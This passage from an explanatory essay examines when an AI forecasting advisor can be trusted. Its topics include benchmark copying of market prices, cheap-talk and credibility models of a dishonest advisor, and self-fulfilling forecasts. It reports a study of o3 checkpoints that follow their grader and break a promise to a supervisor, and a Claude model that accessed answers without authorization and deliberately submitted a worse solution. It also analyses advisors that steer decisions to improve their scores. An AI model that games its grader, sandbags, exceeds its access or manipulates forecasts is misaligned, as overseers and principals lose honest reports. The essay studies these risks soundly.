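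The benchmark's own documents support the method. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the scale as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Applying this formula to Dominus's Brier scores gives the last four figures in the table. Bastani and colleagues describe the same ten-day lag and use the market's Brier score to measure difficulty.

Dominus's headline claim is less secure. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. But Dominus's own analysis, which produced these counts, compared entrants with the price on the due date, not the older price they were shown. Repeating the older price worsens the Brier score by about 0.008, so an entrant that copied it exactly could be among the 442. On the leaderboard, repeating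 the price shown scores 70.9, and 204 of the 273 systems did no better than that, though Dominus did not test those differences for significance.

A system with web search could also look up the newer price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that xAI gave its model search tools. A system could therefore score up to about 72.3 by copying the price, but not the 76.6 that Cassi scored or the superforecasters' 75.6. The superforecasters had also seen prices.

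Those two leads over the due-date price have p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus does not correct them for the number of tests because others had already singled out both forecasters. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked high on market questions, so the system's p-value probably makes its lead look more certain than it is.

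An advisor that does worse than the price may still know something the market doesn't, like the system in *AIA Forecaster*.

A copied forecast can still be good. If a market gives the treaty a 2% chance and the advisor repeats that figure, the principal should trust it as much as she trusts the market. But she shouldn't count the advisor as a second opinion, or expect it to forecast as well on questions that no market covers.

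The principal can guard against an advisor that copies other people's forecasts by testing it where it has nothing to copy. Metaculus (2022) found that a bot that copied the median human forecast would have won one of its tournaments and taken about 15% of the prize money. Metaculus responded by hiding the median for the first part of each question. It estimated that hiding the median for 20 to 30% of the time would have put even a more sophisticated copier in the bottom half.

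### An advisor with its own aims

An advisor might know a great deal and use that knowledge for purposes the principal doesn't share. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. A forecast about a treaty in 2040 comes close to cheap talk because nobody can score it for years.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose the advisor knows the right probability, and the principal considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. She wants to believe the right figure, but the advisor wants her to believe one 10 points higher. If she took its reports at face value, it would add 10 points. If she subtracted 10, it would add 20, and so on, so she can't rely on exact numbers.

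She can rely on the advisor if it chooses between two vaguer reports, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which she would take to mean 15% and 65% on average. When the right figure is exactly 30%, the advisor wants her to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. When the right figure is lower, the advisor prefers that she believe 15%, and when it is higher, 65%, so the advisor has no reason to lie. The less their aims differ, the more detail the advisor can credibly report. An advisor that wants to shift her belief by only one point can credibly tell her which of up to seven ranges contains the right figure. If it wants to shift her belief by 25 points or more, she can learn nothing from it.

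In that model the principal knows what the advisor wants. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers a listener who doesn't know whether her advisor is a friend or an enemy. She consults it repeatedly, on matters of varying importance, and finds out each time whether it told the truth. An enemy may then do best by being truthful on minor matters, to keep her trust until the stakes are high enough. Suppose it gains 1 by misleading her on an ordinary question and 50 by misleading her about the treaty, and she stops listening once she catches it lying. If it thinks the chance that she will ask about the treaty later is more than 2%, it does better to tell the truth for now.

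A record of minor questions can't expose such an advisor. Suppose the principal thinks it 5% likely that the advisor is dishonest, which is odds of 1 to 19. If honest and dishonest advisors are equally accurate on minor questions, each success has a likelihood ratio of 1. After *n* successes her odds are

(1/19) × 1ⁿ = 1/19

and her suspicion is still 5%, whether *n* is ten or ten thousand. The successes do show that the advisor is skilled, but a capable enemy would be skilled as well.

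Her suspicion changes only when she observes something that honest and dishonest advisors would do at different rates. If a dishonest advisor revealed its dishonesty on 1% of minor questions, 100 questions without an incident would lower her suspicion to 1.9%. She would learn faster by asking questions that seem important but to which she secretly knows the answer. If a dishonest advisor would lie on half of these, five truthful answers would lower her suspicion to 0.16% from the same starting point. But if a dishonest advisor can tell that they are tests, it will answer truthfully, and the likelihood ratio will return to 1.

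The forecast itself can also be evidence of whether the advisor is honest. Suppose a dishonest advisor would want to discourage work on the treaty and so would always report 2% or less, whereas an honest one would report 2% or less on one in five such questions. When she hears 2%, her probability that the advisor is dishonest rises from 5% to 21%. A report of 30% would reduce it to zero, provided she has guessed correctly what a dishonest advisor would want.

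A dishonest advisor that makes forecasts has an advantage over Sobel's enemy, because the principal can rarely tell that a probability was false. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of a treaty and the advisor says 2%, there will be no treaty nine times out of ten, and the advisor will then score better than if it had said 10%.

### Models that aim at the grader

Most of the evidence about current models concerns a different aim, getting a good grade. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

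In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were following the grader or the people it was supposed to stand in for by changing what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The more the two copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more the model was following the grader. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, this difference grew during training. The difference between copies changed comparatively little when the documents instead gave users and leadership opposing preferences.

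In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

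Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from newer models. In one case Anthropic reported, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because it thought a perfect score would look suspicious. A principal who saw only the score would have learned little about the model's skill or honesty.

The o3 results come from short coding tasks and a single training run without safety training. The increase was weaker or uncertain on some tasks. None of the tasks involved forecasting, so the study doesn't show that AI forecasters misreport their credences. If developers grade a model's forecasts against outcomes with a proper scoring rule, a model that cares only about its grade does best by reporting what it believes.

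The danger is greater for questions that don't resolve during training. Suppose developers grade long-range forecasts by how closely they match an expert panel's views. A model that tries to maximize its grade will report its best guess of what the panel thinks. It might give a principal 10% for the treaty when its own evidence points to 2%, even though its record on resolved questions is excellent. An experiment that changes what the model believes about its grader could reveal this discrepancy, but a longer record of resolved questions could not.

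### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also earn a good score by affecting what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high figure are more likely to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

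*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

A forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if *f*(*p*) = *p*. The self-fulfilling forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of them would be perfectly calibrated over many similar banks, but a forecast of 90% would lead to nine times as many bank runs as a forecast of 10%.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
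|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An advisor that wants only a good Brier score has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which spares the bank, to the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it. It would score better than with either by announcing that a run is certain, but that would be dishonest because the advisor knows that the probability would then be 94.6%.

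A much weaker influence can distort a forecast too. Suppose the treaty has a 10% chance if the advisor publishes 10%, and each percentage point the advisor cuts from its forecast lowers the actual chance by a tenth of a point, perhaps because donors lose heart. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 10%, with an expected Brier score of 0.090. But the advisor gets its best expected score, 0.088, by publishing 5%, which leaves the treaty with a 9.5% chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report normally does best, creates an incentive to publish inaccurate forecasts in some situations.

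For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the principal knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the rule has to penalize similar errors very unequally. Suppose each one-point change in the forecast can move the actual probability by up to one point, and the principal wants honesty to within one percentage point. Under this rule, a small misreport near 67% lowers the advisor's expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even for yes-or-no questions, when there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the special rule favors either the highest or the lowest, which for the bank means 90% or 10%.

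Developers can remove the incentive by changing how they train the advisor. They can publish a forecast, see how often the event happens, move the forecast to that frequency, and repeat. At each step the advisor learns to match the outcomes it sees and isn't rewarded for changing them. If the newspaper's first forecast is 50%, the probability of a run is 47.6%, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 10%. If the first forecast is 65%, the probability is 66.0%, and the forecast rises to 90%. The advisor ends up honest in both cases, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

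Forecasts can also change events by changing the principal's own decision. Suppose the treaty has a 30% chance with a funder's grant and a 2% chance without it, and the funder asks the advisor for both figures. She can later score only the forecast for the choice she made. If the advisor is honest and she makes the grant, its expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. If it falsely says the chance is 2% either way, she doesn't make the grant and its expected score is 0.02. An advisor that wants a good record therefore has an incentive to talk her out of the grant.

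Oesterheld and colleagues mention a remedy by Chen and others (2014), in which the funder makes her choice partly at random. If she divides each score by the probability she had assigned to the choice she made, the advisor can't improve its expected total by steering her. But she must then sometimes refuse a grant she thinks is worthwhile, or make one she thinks isn't.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) avoids this cost by having the funder consult two advisors and reward each for the amount by which it outscores the other. If both know the same facts, neither gains from steering the funder toward the more predictable choice, because its rival benefits just as much. Suppose one advisor falsely says 2% with the grant, the other honestly says 30%, and the funder makes the grant because she acts on the more hopeful report. The dishonest advisor then expects to score 0.08 worse than its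 rival.
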